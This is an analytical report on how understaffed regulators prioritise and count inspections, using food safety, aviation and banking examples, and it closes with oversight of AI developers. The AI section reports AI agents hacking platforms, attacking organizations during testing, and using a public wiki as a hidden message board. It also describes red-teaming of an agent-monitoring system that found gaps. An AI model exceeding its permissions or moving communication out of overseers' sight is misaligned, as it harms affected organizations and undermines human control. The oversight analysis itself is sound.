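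Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the plants that had been polluting most. More honest reports therefore led to cleaner plants, even though auditors had no power to punish anyone.

The researchers introduced the main changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A regulator that assigned auditors at random but let plants keep paying them might benefit much less. Pollution is also easier to recheck than most of what inspectors look at. Two engineers with the same instrument should get similar readings from a chimney, but two experienced examiners may honestly disagree about whether a bank's managers are competent.

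Repeat checks deter cheating only if auditors have something to lose. Suppose an auditor saves $500 by inventing the readings, and the office rechecks one audit in five. The penalty for getting caught must then exceed $2,500. If the auditor makes a profit of $250 on each assignment, losing more than ten future assignments would be enough.

### The peanut plant that paid its auditor

In the United States, food companies often require their suppliers to pass a private audit, which the supplier usually pays for. In 2008 and 2009, *Salmonella* in peanut products made more than 700 people ill and may have contributed to nine deaths. Investigators traced the outbreak to a Peanut Corporation of America plant in Blakely, Georgia. A private auditor had rated the plant "superior" in the spring of 2008.

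Michael Moss and Andrew Martin described the audit of the Peanut Corporation's plant in *Food Problems Elude Private Inspectors* (The New York Times, 2009). The company paid for the audit and knew in advance when the auditor was coming. He had less than a day to check the whole plant. His expertise was in fresh produce, and he did not know that peanuts were prone to *Salmonella*. He was not required to test for it.

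Nestlé, by contrast, sent its own auditors to the same supplier's Blakely plant in 2002 and to another of its plants, in Texas, in 2006, and rejected both plants. Nestlé was paying for the audits and would have suffered from a bad supplier, so its auditors had no reason to be lenient.

Paying auditors independently of the Peanut Corporation would not have fixed everything, because the company also shipped products with false laboratory certificates. An honest auditor with only a day at the plant might have believed the paperwork. Courts later sent several of the company's executives and managers to prison.

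### Staff hours and how to choose

Supervising any substitute takes staff time, which an understaffed office has to take from its own inspections. The hypothetical ten-person food office has 3,000 hours for lower-risk plants, enough for 60 of the 100 visits due this year at 50 hours each. If each visit finds 80 percent of a plant's serious faults, the office will find 48 percent of the serious faults at all 100 plants.

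The hours for each substitute are rough assumptions that a manager should replace with real figures:

- A remote inspection takes 20 hours, and one in five leads to a full visit. The average is 30 hours per plant.
- Delegation takes eight hours to approve and supervise the plant's own inspectors and four to read their report. The office reinspects one plant in five, which adds ten hours on average, for a total of 22.
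- An outside audit takes two hours to assign and pay for and four to read. Reinspecting one plant in five again adds ten, for a total of 16. The audit fee is extra, though the office could charge plants for it.

Outside auditors take less supervision than delegation because each one visits many plants, so the office has fewer people to vet.

With outside auditors, the office could cover all 100 plants by inspecting 41 itself and sending auditors to the other 59. With delegation, it could inspect 28 and delegate the other 72. Remote checks of all 100 plants, plus the 20 or so visits they prompted, would take all 3,000 hours.

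The office could cover every plant and still find fewer faults than if it postponed 40 inspections. To improve on postponement, audits would have to find at least 12 percent of the faults at the plants they cover, delegated checks 23 percent and remote inspections 48 percent. The thresholds for audits and delegated checks are lower partly because the office's own reinspections would find some faults. If remote inspections find only 30 percent, the office would find more faults by making its 60 visits and postponing the rest.

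| Option | When to choose it | What it tends to miss | Staff hours per plant | Share of faults it must find to beat postponing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postpone the visit | The office can set a new date and expects to keep it | Everything, until the visit | Almost none now, 50 later | – |
| Remote inspection | The question is narrow or mainly about records, or travel is unsafe | Physical conditions and anything the firm doesn't show | 30 | 48% |
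| Delegation to the firm | The firm has expertise the office lacks, and the office can recheck its work | Bad news that employees feel pressure to keep quiet | 22 | 23% |
| Outside auditor | The office can assign and pay the auditor, and an independent person can repeat the check | Faults outside the auditor's expertise, and deliberate fraud | 16, plus the fee | 12% |

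## How completion figures can hide missed work

An office can raise its completion rate without doing more inspections by counting remote checks as full inspections, counting visits that ended at a locked gate, or moving due dates. Nobody has to lie, and there may be a good reason for each practice. But legislators who see a single percentage will probably take it for *coverage*, the share of inspections due that inspectors completed.

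### The FDA's due-date tracker

Since fiscal 2018, the FDA has used software called the FSMA Tracker, named after the Food Safety Modernization Act, to work out which domestic food plants it must inspect each year. Every plant has a "cover-by" date, the end of its required three- or five-year inspection interval. Each year's list consists of the plants due that year and those already overdue.

The FDA keeps missed plants on its inspection list, which is a good design. The fiscal 2023 list had 22,414 plants, about 5,000 more than would come due in a year with no backlog. But the FDA measures its progress through the list poorly, because it counts attempted inspections as well as completed ones.

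### Attempted inspections

The FDA has counted "attempted" inspections toward its legal inspection targets. In these, an investigator tries to inspect a plant but can't, usually because the plant isn't operating that day or has gone out of business. GAO found that attempts made up nearly one in three of the domestic inspections counted toward the targets from fiscal 2018 through 2023. The share was less than 2 percent abroad, where the FDA generally announces its visits.

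FDA officials told GAO that attempted inspections often confirm that a plant has closed, which helps keep the agency's list accurate. That is a fair reason to record them, since permanently closed plants don't need inspecting. GAO accepted that some wasted trips are inevitable when visits are unannounced. But it criticized the FDA for not doing enough to avoid them, because investigators were losing time they could have spent completing inspections.

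The FDA's reason doesn't apply to plants that will reopen. HHS OIG's *FDA Food Safety Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities* (2025) counted 8,732 seasonal or temporarily closed plants that investigators had attempted to inspect from fiscal 2017 through 2023, and only 3,237 that were permanently out of business. The FDA generally plans to return within a year of an attempt, but 88 percent of the seasonal and temporarily closed plants had no physical inspection during the rest of the seven-year period.

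Some of those attempts came too late in the period for a return visit. But if a seventh of the plants had their attempt in the final year, leaving those plants out would lower the figure only to about 86 percent.

The FDA completed inspections at only 34 percent of the plants due in fiscal 2023, but counting attempted inspections raises the figure to 49 percent. Even if every plant with only an attempted inspection had closed for good and come off the list, the agency would have inspected just 40 percent of the rest.

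Auditors have had trouble telling whether this problem is fixed. HHS OIG recommended improvements in 2017 and marked them as implemented in March 2020, but attempted inspections remained common. GAO made a similar recommendation in January 2025 and had closed it by June 2026 because the FDA had new procedures for confirming that a plant is open before an investigator goes there. HHS OIG still lists its own 2025 recommendation on the subject as open. The best evidence of a fix would be a fall in the share of inspections that are attempted but not completed.

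### Moving the due date

The FDA rescheduled inspections of lower-risk plants from fiscal 2024, which freed investigators to inspect overdue high-risk plants. This was a sensible use of scarce staff. It would have hidden missed work only if the agency had stopped measuring its performance against the five-year legal interval, and officials said they would keep using that interval.

Suppose investigators last visited a lower-risk plant on June 1, 2019, so the law required the next inspection by June 1, 2024. If managers move the visit to June 2026, an inspection that month will count as on time under the new schedule, even though it is two years past the legal deadline. The office needs the new date to plan its work, but it also needs the original deadline to judge whether that work was late.

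Regulators can also lose track of plants when they don't promptly reschedule missed inspections. HHS OIG found that the FDA had not set a timely new date for 19 percent of the high-risk plants it had failed to inspect within three years. The FDA had rescheduled eight of them for more than five years later.

### Four figures for the same year

A hypothetical office has 100 inspections due this year. Managers postpone 20 to a later year. Of the other 80, inspectors complete 40, attempt 20 without completing them, and never get to the last 20. They do 16 of the completed inspections remotely, and in those they see only half of the items on the checklist.

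| What the office counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completed and attempted inspections, leaving out rescheduled ones | (40 + 20) ÷ (100 − 20) | 75% |
| Completed inspections, leaving out rescheduled ones | 40 ÷ 80 | 50% |
| Completed inspections out of all those due (coverage) | 40 ÷ 100 | 40% |
| Completed inspections, with remote ones counted as half | (24 + 8) ÷ 100 | 32% |

The office can truthfully report that it acted on 60 of the 80 inspections in its revised plan, or 75 percent. But inspectors did the equivalent of only 32 full inspections, so coverage is 40 percent. Even that figure may overstate coverage if the unchecked items are the most important.

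The total should exclude firms that have closed permanently. If five of the 20 attempts were at such firms, coverage would be 40 out of 95, or 42 percent.

If managers postponed inspections at the same 20 firms every year, the office could keep reporting a 75 percent completion rate while those firms were never visited. The office could catch this by also reporting the share of firms that have gone longer than the required interval without a full inspection, because attempted visits and rescheduling don't improve that figure.

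In a similar analysis of plants in continuous operation, HHS OIG found that 26 percent of high-risk plants had no inspection in the three years through fiscal 2023, and 34 percent of lower-risk plants had none in five years. The pandemic explains part of this, but when the auditors allowed an extra year for the lower-risk plants, 21 percent still had no inspection.

Published totals also need clear definitions. For fiscal 2023, GAO counted 7,590 domestic plants inspected and HHS OIG counted 10,151. The likely reason is that GAO included only plants due for inspection that year, while HHS OIG included any plant inspected.

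The FDA is shifting more routine domestic inspections to the states, according to National Law Review's *FDA Continues Shift of Inspections to States and Development of AI Tools* (2026). If the FDA reported only its own inspections, readers couldn't tell whether a drop in the total meant that plants had gone uninspected or that states had inspected them instead.

### Why 98 percent of follow-ups can become 9 percent

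The FDA's 98 percent follow-up rate for the most serious food safety violations shows how much a definition can affect a completion figure. HHS OIG examined 769 such violations from fiscal 2017 on and found that investigators had returned within six months for only 9 percent, between six months and a year for 30 percent, and after more than a year for 52 percent. They had not returned at all for 8 percent.

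Both figures can be right because the FDA's figure covers a single year and counts follow-up activities that may not include a visit, while the auditors counted only new inspections. The FDA also objected to how the auditors measured delay. Its method leaves out time spent on warning letters and other enforcement, and some firms need longer to correct their faults.

The auditors chose the six-month limit, and a different limit would give a different result. But even after a full year, investigators had not returned for about 60 percent of the violations. An office that reports a follow-up rate should say what counts as a follow-up and how soon it must happen.

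### When inspections find less

Inspections can become less thorough without any change in the number completed. One sign is that inspectors find fewer faults, though that can also mean that firms have improved.

The FDA found significant violations at 222 of the 12,595 domestic plants it inspected in fiscal 2017, or 1.8 percent. In fiscal 2023, it found them at 56 of 10,151, or 0.6 percent. The number of plants inspected fell by 19 percent, but the number with significant violations fell by 75 percent.

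Part of the reason may be that the FDA was inspecting a smaller share of high-risk plants, about 42 percent in fiscal 2022 and 2023, down from 55 percent in 2017. This can't explain most of the drop, because even if all the significant violations had been at high-risk plants, the change would have lowered the overall rate only to about 1.4 percent. Plants may have become cleaner, or investigators may have become less thorough or more lenient. The FDA agreed with HHS OIG that it should look into the reasons.

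*How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) provides better evidence that thoroughness varies. It examines how inspectors' schedules affect what they report, using 12,017 inspections of restaurants and other food businesses. The data came from 86 inspectors and 3,399 businesses in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey, according to Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors’ schedules could end many violations* (2018).

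Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel compared visits by the same inspector to the same business at different points in the inspector's working day. A strict inspector or a dirty kitchen therefore can't explain the differences. They also adjusted for the month, the year, the type of inspection and whether it took place around lunchtime. The average visit lasted 63 minutes and produced 2.4 violations. Their *Online Supplement* gives these effects:

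| Circumstances of the visit | Change in violations cited |
|---|---|
| Each hour the inspector had already spent inspecting that day | 3.7% fewer |
| A visit that might run past the end of the inspector's usual shift | 5.0% fewer |
| Each violation cited at the previous business | 1.7% more |
| A clear decline in compliance at the previous business | About 8% more |
| A clear improvement at the previous business | No detectable change |

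With the first two effects combined, an inspector who has already spent three hours inspecting and may finish late would cite about 15 percent fewer violations than on the first visit that morning, but the office's total would count both visits equally.

Inspectors seem to miss violations late in the day partly because they are tired and partly because they want to go home. Visits were 3.1 percent shorter for each hour an inspector had already spent inspecting that day, and inspectors cited violations at a slower pace. When a visit might run past the end of a shift, they kept up their pace but finished sooner. They cited fewer minor violations on these visits, but Ibanez and Toffel found no clear drop in citations for critical violations, which contribute most directly to illness.

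The study was not a randomized experiment, so inspectors might have been saving cleaner businesses for the end of the day. *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017), an earlier version of the study, tested this and concluded that it did not explain the fatigue effect. Nobody knows how many violations were really there, either, so an inspector who cites more violations after leaving a filthy kitchen may be noticing more or may just be harsher about borderline cases.

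That uncertainty affects the study's main estimate that inspectors would detect 11 percent more violations if offices eliminated the effects of the daily schedule and doubled those of the previous visit. The estimate is a best case, and it treats every additional citation as a real violation that inspectors now miss.

The effects are small enough that a visit late in the day is still much better than no visit. An office clearing a backlog can reasonably add a fourth visit to an inspector's day, but it should schedule the riskiest firm first. It should also record when each visit starts and ends, so managers can see whether inspections are getting shorter as the number of visits rises.

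### A usable record of missed work

An office can avoid most of these problems by keeping one entry for every inspection that comes due, whether or not it happens.

| Field | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The firm and the check required | Routine inspection of Plant 27 |
| Due date | The original deadline, which stays the same | April 15, 2026 |
| Status | Completed, partly completed, attempted, postponed, not started or firm closed | Partly completed by video on April 10 |
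| Reason missed | The main cause, from a short list | No travel money |
| Items unseen | Everything on the checklist that inspectors did not see | Drains, cold store and roof |
| Delay accepted by | The manager who agreed to wait | Deputy director |
| New date | When inspectors will do the rest | September 15, 2026 |

Inspection records need separate fields for the original due date and the new date so that rescheduling doesn't erase a missed deadline. An inspection counts as completed, and the next required interval begins, only when inspectors have seen every required item.

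The list of reasons should separate problems that need different solutions. More inspectors won't help if the obstacle is the travel budget, and neither more inspectors nor more travel money will help if the firm was closed that day. It should also have no catch-all like the "not observable" code at the FAA's United office, which hid shortages.

Recording which manager accepted the delay lets others question the decision later. But approval has to be quick, or inspectors will be tempted to choose a status that doesn't require it.

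The record takes little time to keep. In the hypothetical year, inspectors completed 24 of the 100 inspections fully and in person, so 76 entries would need an explanation. At ten minutes each, the explanations would take less than 13 hours in total.

Someone outside the inspection team should also check a random sample of the "completed" entries against inspectors' notes and travel claims. If one in five entries were wrong, a sample of ten would have about an 89 percent chance of including at least one wrong entry.

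### Whether to publish the gaps

Legislators can use public inspection records to see which checks aren't happening. CBS News' *Farm linked to cyclosporiasis outbreak hadn't been inspected in 7 years* (2026) used such records to trace the FDA's visits to a Mexican farm linked to an outbreak of an intestinal infection. It also found that the FDA had inspected only 4.5 percent of the foreign manufacturers behind most non-meat food shipments since 2023. According to HealthDay, The Washington Post similarly combined inspection and import records and found that the FDA had inspected 7.6 percent of major foreign produce suppliers since 2009.

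A spokeswoman for the FDA's parent department told CBS News that a single inspection statistic leaves out the rest of the agency's oversight. The FDA also tests food at the border and reviews importers' records, which is a reason to publish figures for those checks alongside the inspection figures.

A more serious objection is that firms can also read the figures. A firm knows when inspectors last visited it, but it may not know whether a long gap is normal. In the earlier example of a plant tempted to skimp on cleaning, managers who expected a visit every three years would comply. If they read that the average gap was five years, they would find skimping profitable.

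An office can reduce this risk by publishing totals without firms' names. It could give the number of overdue inspections by risk class, length of delay and reason, and merge any group of fewer than ten firms with another group, because a table showing one overdue dairy in a small state would identify that dairy. HHS OIG reported the eight high-risk plants whose inspections had distant new dates without naming them, so Congress learned about the problem but readers could not identify the plants.

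Leaving out the names of firms that weren't inspected does little to hide them if the office also publishes a named list of completed inspections, because anyone with a full list of firms can work out which ones are missing. The office could delay the named list, or publish the details of a missed inspection only after inspectors have made the visit.

In an industry with only a handful of firms, readers can identify individual firms from the totals. The office could instead publish one coverage figure for all firms there and give the full record in confidence to auditors and a legislative committee. Publicizing its random inspections would also help preserve deterrence when coverage is low.

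## The staff and duties of bodies that oversee AI developers

An office that audits *AI developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, has few firms to cover. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set no required interval for inspecting a developer, so an office can leave one unchecked for years and have no backlog to report.

### The EU AI Office and its powers

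The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. On August 2, 2026, it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

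*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three steps by which the office's powers escalate. The office can first demand documents and information. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, withdraw the model. Before the second and third steps, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make any promises the developer offers there legally binding.

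Fines can reach 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to withholding information or access (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), though Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for that.

The office can also inspect premises and interview people there, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes this power only for certain AI systems, such as those a developer builds on its own model. For the model itself, the office relies on information requests and technical access. The office also cannot yet enforce the rules for some models. Those on the market before August 2, 2025, generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

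None of these powers has a set schedule. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, from the European Commission, calls informal technical talks with developers the office's "first tool of choice" and says the office "may" use its formal powers if those talks fall short.

### How many people supervise the models

In June 2026, the European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff, of whom only a little over 40 worked in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave these figures to the European Parliament, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

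The total is misleading because much of the office promotes AI. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, four of which work on areas such as robotics, innovation and health. The other two, AI Safety and Regulation and Compliance, together had 71 people when enforcement began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Some of the 71 probably spend little time on the most advanced models, since the office also enforces rules on chatbots, deepfakes and banned uses of AI. The best estimate of how many people check those models is therefore about 40.

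Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for full enforcement of the AI Act, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. The Commission expects about 40 more posts in the two units during 2027. If it fills them all and loses nobody, the units will have 111 people. Even if all of them supervise models, that is 49 fewer than Pour Demain recommended. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the two units.

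Both estimates come from people who want stricter enforcement. Comparing required work with usable hours would not show whether the office has enough staff, because most of its work is optional. Forty people may be plenty to read documents but far too few to test every major model.

The posts would take time to fill even with more money. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million. Hiring took several months, and some applicants accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff must be EU citizens, and the Commission is under pressure to balance nationalities. At least two people had left that year for the UK's AI Security Institute.

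The office then had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of 2025, for a total of about 160. Six months after that deadline, it still reported having "more than 140". Applications for its lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but Transformer reported that the post was still empty in autumn 2025. The Commission had filled it by August 2026. The team that examined Signature Bank had similar trouble finding a leader.

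### What the office has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents AI companies. Mondaq dates them to August 29, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Virkkunen had already told journalists about them that week.

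One set of requests asked developers about security, testing by outside experts and how they monitor their models after release, and the other asked about copyright and training data. The Commission confirmed on September 1 that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*. Mondaq attributes that number to the copyright requests alone, so it doesn't reliably show how many developers received safety questions. Virkkunen later said that all the main AI companies had received them and replied, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

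These safety questions are the closest thing yet to a routine inspection of AI developers. In May, Christoph argued that writing to every developer that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice would set a baseline and expose gaps early, whereas waiting for a failure would make the office reactive. The August requests mostly fit the first approach, although they came after accidents that summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had attacked three organizations during testing.

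The next round of questions was plainly for-cause. On November 6, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which ones affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed. Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports but still had incomplete information, and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

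Staff were still analyzing the August replies when the November questions went out. If the same 40 people handle both, incidents could push the general review aside, as accidents did at the FAA's United office. Nobody has shown that this happened. The staff could check by recording when each reply arrived and when they finished assessing it.

The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Commission confirmed on September 7 that OpenAI had reported an incident in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but it would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI complied.

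By early December, the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far. That suggests it had not yet used its legal power to evaluate either company's models.

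By September 10, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos before the AI Office could demand it. The Commission was still building its own secure environments for testing models that month, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until those are ready, the AI Office will have to rely on other organizations' facilities for some of its evaluations, however many staff it hires.

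### National institutes that test by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute has more specialists than the EU AI Office but no comparable legal powers. The government launched it in 2023, and by August 2025 it had about 250 staff. About 90 of them were technical, more than twice the number of people in the EU office's entire AI safety unit in June 2026. The institute tests advanced models and studies their risks, but it depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

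Transformer gives several reasons why the institute grew faster. The institute can pay more than normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. It also began with £100 million (about $135 million), compared with $55 million for the EU office. Having no regulatory work probably helps too, because researchers can spend their time on models instead of legal files.

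In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The Commerce Department gave the center its present name in June 2025 and told it to test models for national security risks and make voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI can't fine a developer or require one to hand over a model. When developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, CAISI can test the model without their help, as it did in 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

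The federal government can also intervene in particular cases. Cornelißen mentions that the United States blocked two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. Such an intervention is different from having inspectors check developers regularly.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish a report when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

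Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The emergency office receives the reports, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law created no team of inspectors to visit developers or test their models.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The department is the state's bank supervisor and closed Signature Bank in 2023, so it has examiners who know how to question a large company's managers, but it will still need people who understand AI models.

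### Private evaluators and METR's two reviews

Private evaluators do some of the closest checking, although they have no legal powers. Virkkunen told reporters that the AI Act requires developers to have outside experts test very capable models. Under the EU's code of practice, which explains how to meet that duty, a developer can be excused if it looks for a qualified evaluator and finds none. A shortage of specialists can therefore reduce outside testing without anyone breaking the rules.

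METR, a nonprofit research group in California, published two reviews in October 2026. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, two researchers from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents. They had deep access to the system and concluded that it had gaps.

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR saw examples that it left out of the public version. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but it found the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

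The OpenAI test took about six person-weeks, not counting preparation and writing. A Bank of Italy inspection, with five people working for 66 days, takes roughly eight to eleven times as much staff time. If each review took 720 hours in all, three times the hours of the OpenAI test, reviewing ten developers twice a year would take 14,400 hours. The 40 people in the EU's AI safety unit have 50,000 usable hours a year, or 1,250 each. The unit therefore probably has enough staff time for regular reviews of this kind, though few of its staff may have the skills to lead one.

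METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which avoids one cause of the false reports in Gujarat. But developers still decide whether to give it access. An AI regulator could get closer to Gujarat's reformed audit system by choosing the evaluator and using its legal powers to obtain access.

### Which duties recur

In this comparison, "regular duties" means work that a law requires the body itself to repeat.

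| Body | Staff or home agency | Power over developers | Regular duties | Optional work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 71 in two enforcement units, a little over 40 of them in AI safety | Can demand information and model access, order changes and, through the Commission, impose fines | Keeping a public list of the most advanced models up to date | Talks, information requests and evaluations |
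| UK AI Security Institute | About 250, including 90 technical staff, in August 2025 | None | None under an AI law | Testing and research |
| US CAISI | National Institute of Standards and Technology | None of its own | None under an AI law | Testing, standards and voluntary agreements |
| California | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Attorney general can seek penalties | Annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports from 2027 | Investigations and lawsuits |
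| New York, from 2027 | Department of Financial Services | State can seek penalties | Annual report | Assessments of developers |
| METR and other private evaluators | Nonprofits and companies | None | None | Reviews that developers agree to |

Most recurring duties fall on developers. In California, they make the annual and quarterly filings. The EU's code of practice calls for a safety report when a developer releases one of the most advanced models, and for updates at least every six months while that model is among the developer's most capable. If ten developers each released four such models a year, the AI Office would receive 40 new reports and have no legal deadline for reading them.

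Reading the reports would not be enough. In an open letter summarized by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Pour Demain and others point out that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. An office could start by adopting a policy on how often it checks such claims, for example by promising to check at least one important claim at every large developer each year. Outsiders could then see if it missed its own deadline.

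### How AI developers differ from older regulated firms

Some methods from the earlier examples won't work for AI because there are so few leading developers. OSHA could learn from a lottery among thousands of workplaces, but an office that oversees ten developers can't detect a 9 percent fall in accidents or build a reliable statistical model to predict which firm will have the next accident. It can visit every firm, so it has less need to rank them. The FAA's plan for a large airline is a better example to follow because it ranks parts of one company's operation. An AI office could rank a developer's security, testing and internal use of models in the same way, and inspect a few lower-ranked parts chosen at random.

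Inspection intervals measured in years are less useful when developers release models often. If a developer releases a major model every three months and an office tests one a year, three out of four models reach the public without a government test. Tying the deadline to each release, or to a large rise in a model's abilities, would make more sense. At Signature Bank, examiners' plans and ratings lagged behind the bank's growth, which shows the danger of a schedule that doesn't keep up with change.

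A check at release would also come too late for some risks. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened during internal testing, so an auditor needs some access to models before their release. The AI Act has exemptions for research, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk.

Developers hold most of the evidence for such a check. An FDA investigator can see a leaking roof, but an AI auditor needs access to the company's test results, logs and computers. Airline inspectors have a milder version of this problem. Inspectors overseeing United could view some safety records only under supervision or in video meetings. In March 2026, an AI Office official said larger developers had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The office can now demand this information, but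 it still has to know what to ask for.

Whistleblowers can help with that, and the AI Office has opened a secure channel for them and separate channels for complaints. These channels help only if someone reads the messages, as the Abbott case showed.

Remote checks may work better for AI than for food plants, because much of what an auditor needs to see is digital. An auditor who can test the model remotely may learn more than one who watches a presentation at the developer's office, because the one running the tests controls what to examine.

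Specialists are scarce in every field covered here, but AI companies can offer AI specialists many times what a regulator pays. The FAA competes with airlines for mechanics and pilots, who are far more numerous than AI specialists. Auditors may also hope to work for the AI companies they audit. Training new staff at an AI regulator will take up experienced colleagues' time, as it does at the FDA.

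Risk scores for AI developers are much less certain because there is no long accident record. An office can estimate how often food plants have serious faults because investigators have inspected thousands of them. In November 2026, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had. Reporting rules will gradually produce better figures, but a developer that looks hard for incidents may report more than one that doesn't, as with airlines' voluntary disclosures. For several years, the scores will mostly reflect expert judgment. Auditors should record the reasons for each score so that others can correct it after an incident.

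The argument about deterrence also applies here, but the fines may be too small to deter developers. For a developer with €10 billion in annual turnover, the largest EU fine is €300 million. If the developer thought it had a 10 percent chance of getting caught, its expected fine would be at most €30 million. A developer that considered only fines would gain by skipping any safety work that cost more than that, including losses from a delayed release. The power to withdraw a model could be a much stronger deterrent, since losing the European market for a few months might cost more than the fine. Developers will take that power seriously only if they think the Commission would use it.

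Other findings depend on how offices work, so they probably apply to AI offices with little change. Urgent cases will still compete with routine reviews for the same people, and a count of completed reviews won't show how much each one covered. An office may also be slow to act on faults it has found, as officials were at Silicon Valley Bank and Boar's Head, especially when a developer's next model is due out in weeks.

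## A year's work plan for a twelve-person AI audit team

A hypothetical team of twelve auditors oversees five AI developers. Every figure for this team is illustrative. Each auditor has 1,500 usable hours a year, so the team has 18,000, and its routine duties fill them exactly:

| Duty | Times a year | Hours each | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-policy review | 5 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Check of a new model release | 15 | 400 | 6,000 |
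| Security review | 5 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Review of internal AI use | 5 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Follow-up check | 30 | 50 | 1,500 |
| Incident intake, per week | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Writing up results | – | – | 1,500 |
| Total | | | 18,000 |

In a safety-policy review, the auditors check whether a developer does what its published safety policy promises. Homewood, Williams and colleagues distinguish this from judging whether the policy would be good enough if the developer followed it, in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). In a release check, the auditors test a new model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behavior. In a security review, they look for ways someone could steal or tamper with a model. Reviews of internal use cover the models a developer uses for its own coding and experiments, sometimes long before releasing them.

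The schedule leaves no time for emergencies. If two urgent investigations arrive during the year and each takes 2,500 hours, they will use 5,000 of the team's 18,000 hours. The team will then leave 28 percent of the routine work undone, and its managers can influence only which work that is.

### What staff would drop without a plan

If nobody decides what to skip, staff will probably do the work that has a deadline and drop the rest. This is an inference from aviation, food and banking regulation, because no AI audit office has published a record of the checks it missed.

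The team would still do most release checks, since each has a launch date and the public is watching. It would also keep up incident intake, because reports keep arriving. Reviews of internal AI use are the most likely to be dropped, because nobody outside the developer sees those models, the reviews have no deadline, and they need the same specialists as the investigations. The FDIC team at Signature Bank canceled or postponed specialist reviews in similar circumstances. Follow-up checks would also suffer, as they did at the FAA office overseeing SkyWest, and so would some security reviews.

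The prediction about release checks is the least certain part. The closest equivalent to these checks at the FAA's United office was certification, which came last. But an airline must wait for its certificate, while many AI developers can launch without an auditor's approval. If the team could hold up a launch, its managers might let developers wait, and release checks would slip instead.

### A plan that reserves hours

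Alternatively, the team can plan in January for 13,000 hours of routine work and decide then what to shorten. It reserves 6,000 hours for security reviews, reviews of internal use and follow-up checks, the three duties that have no deadline.

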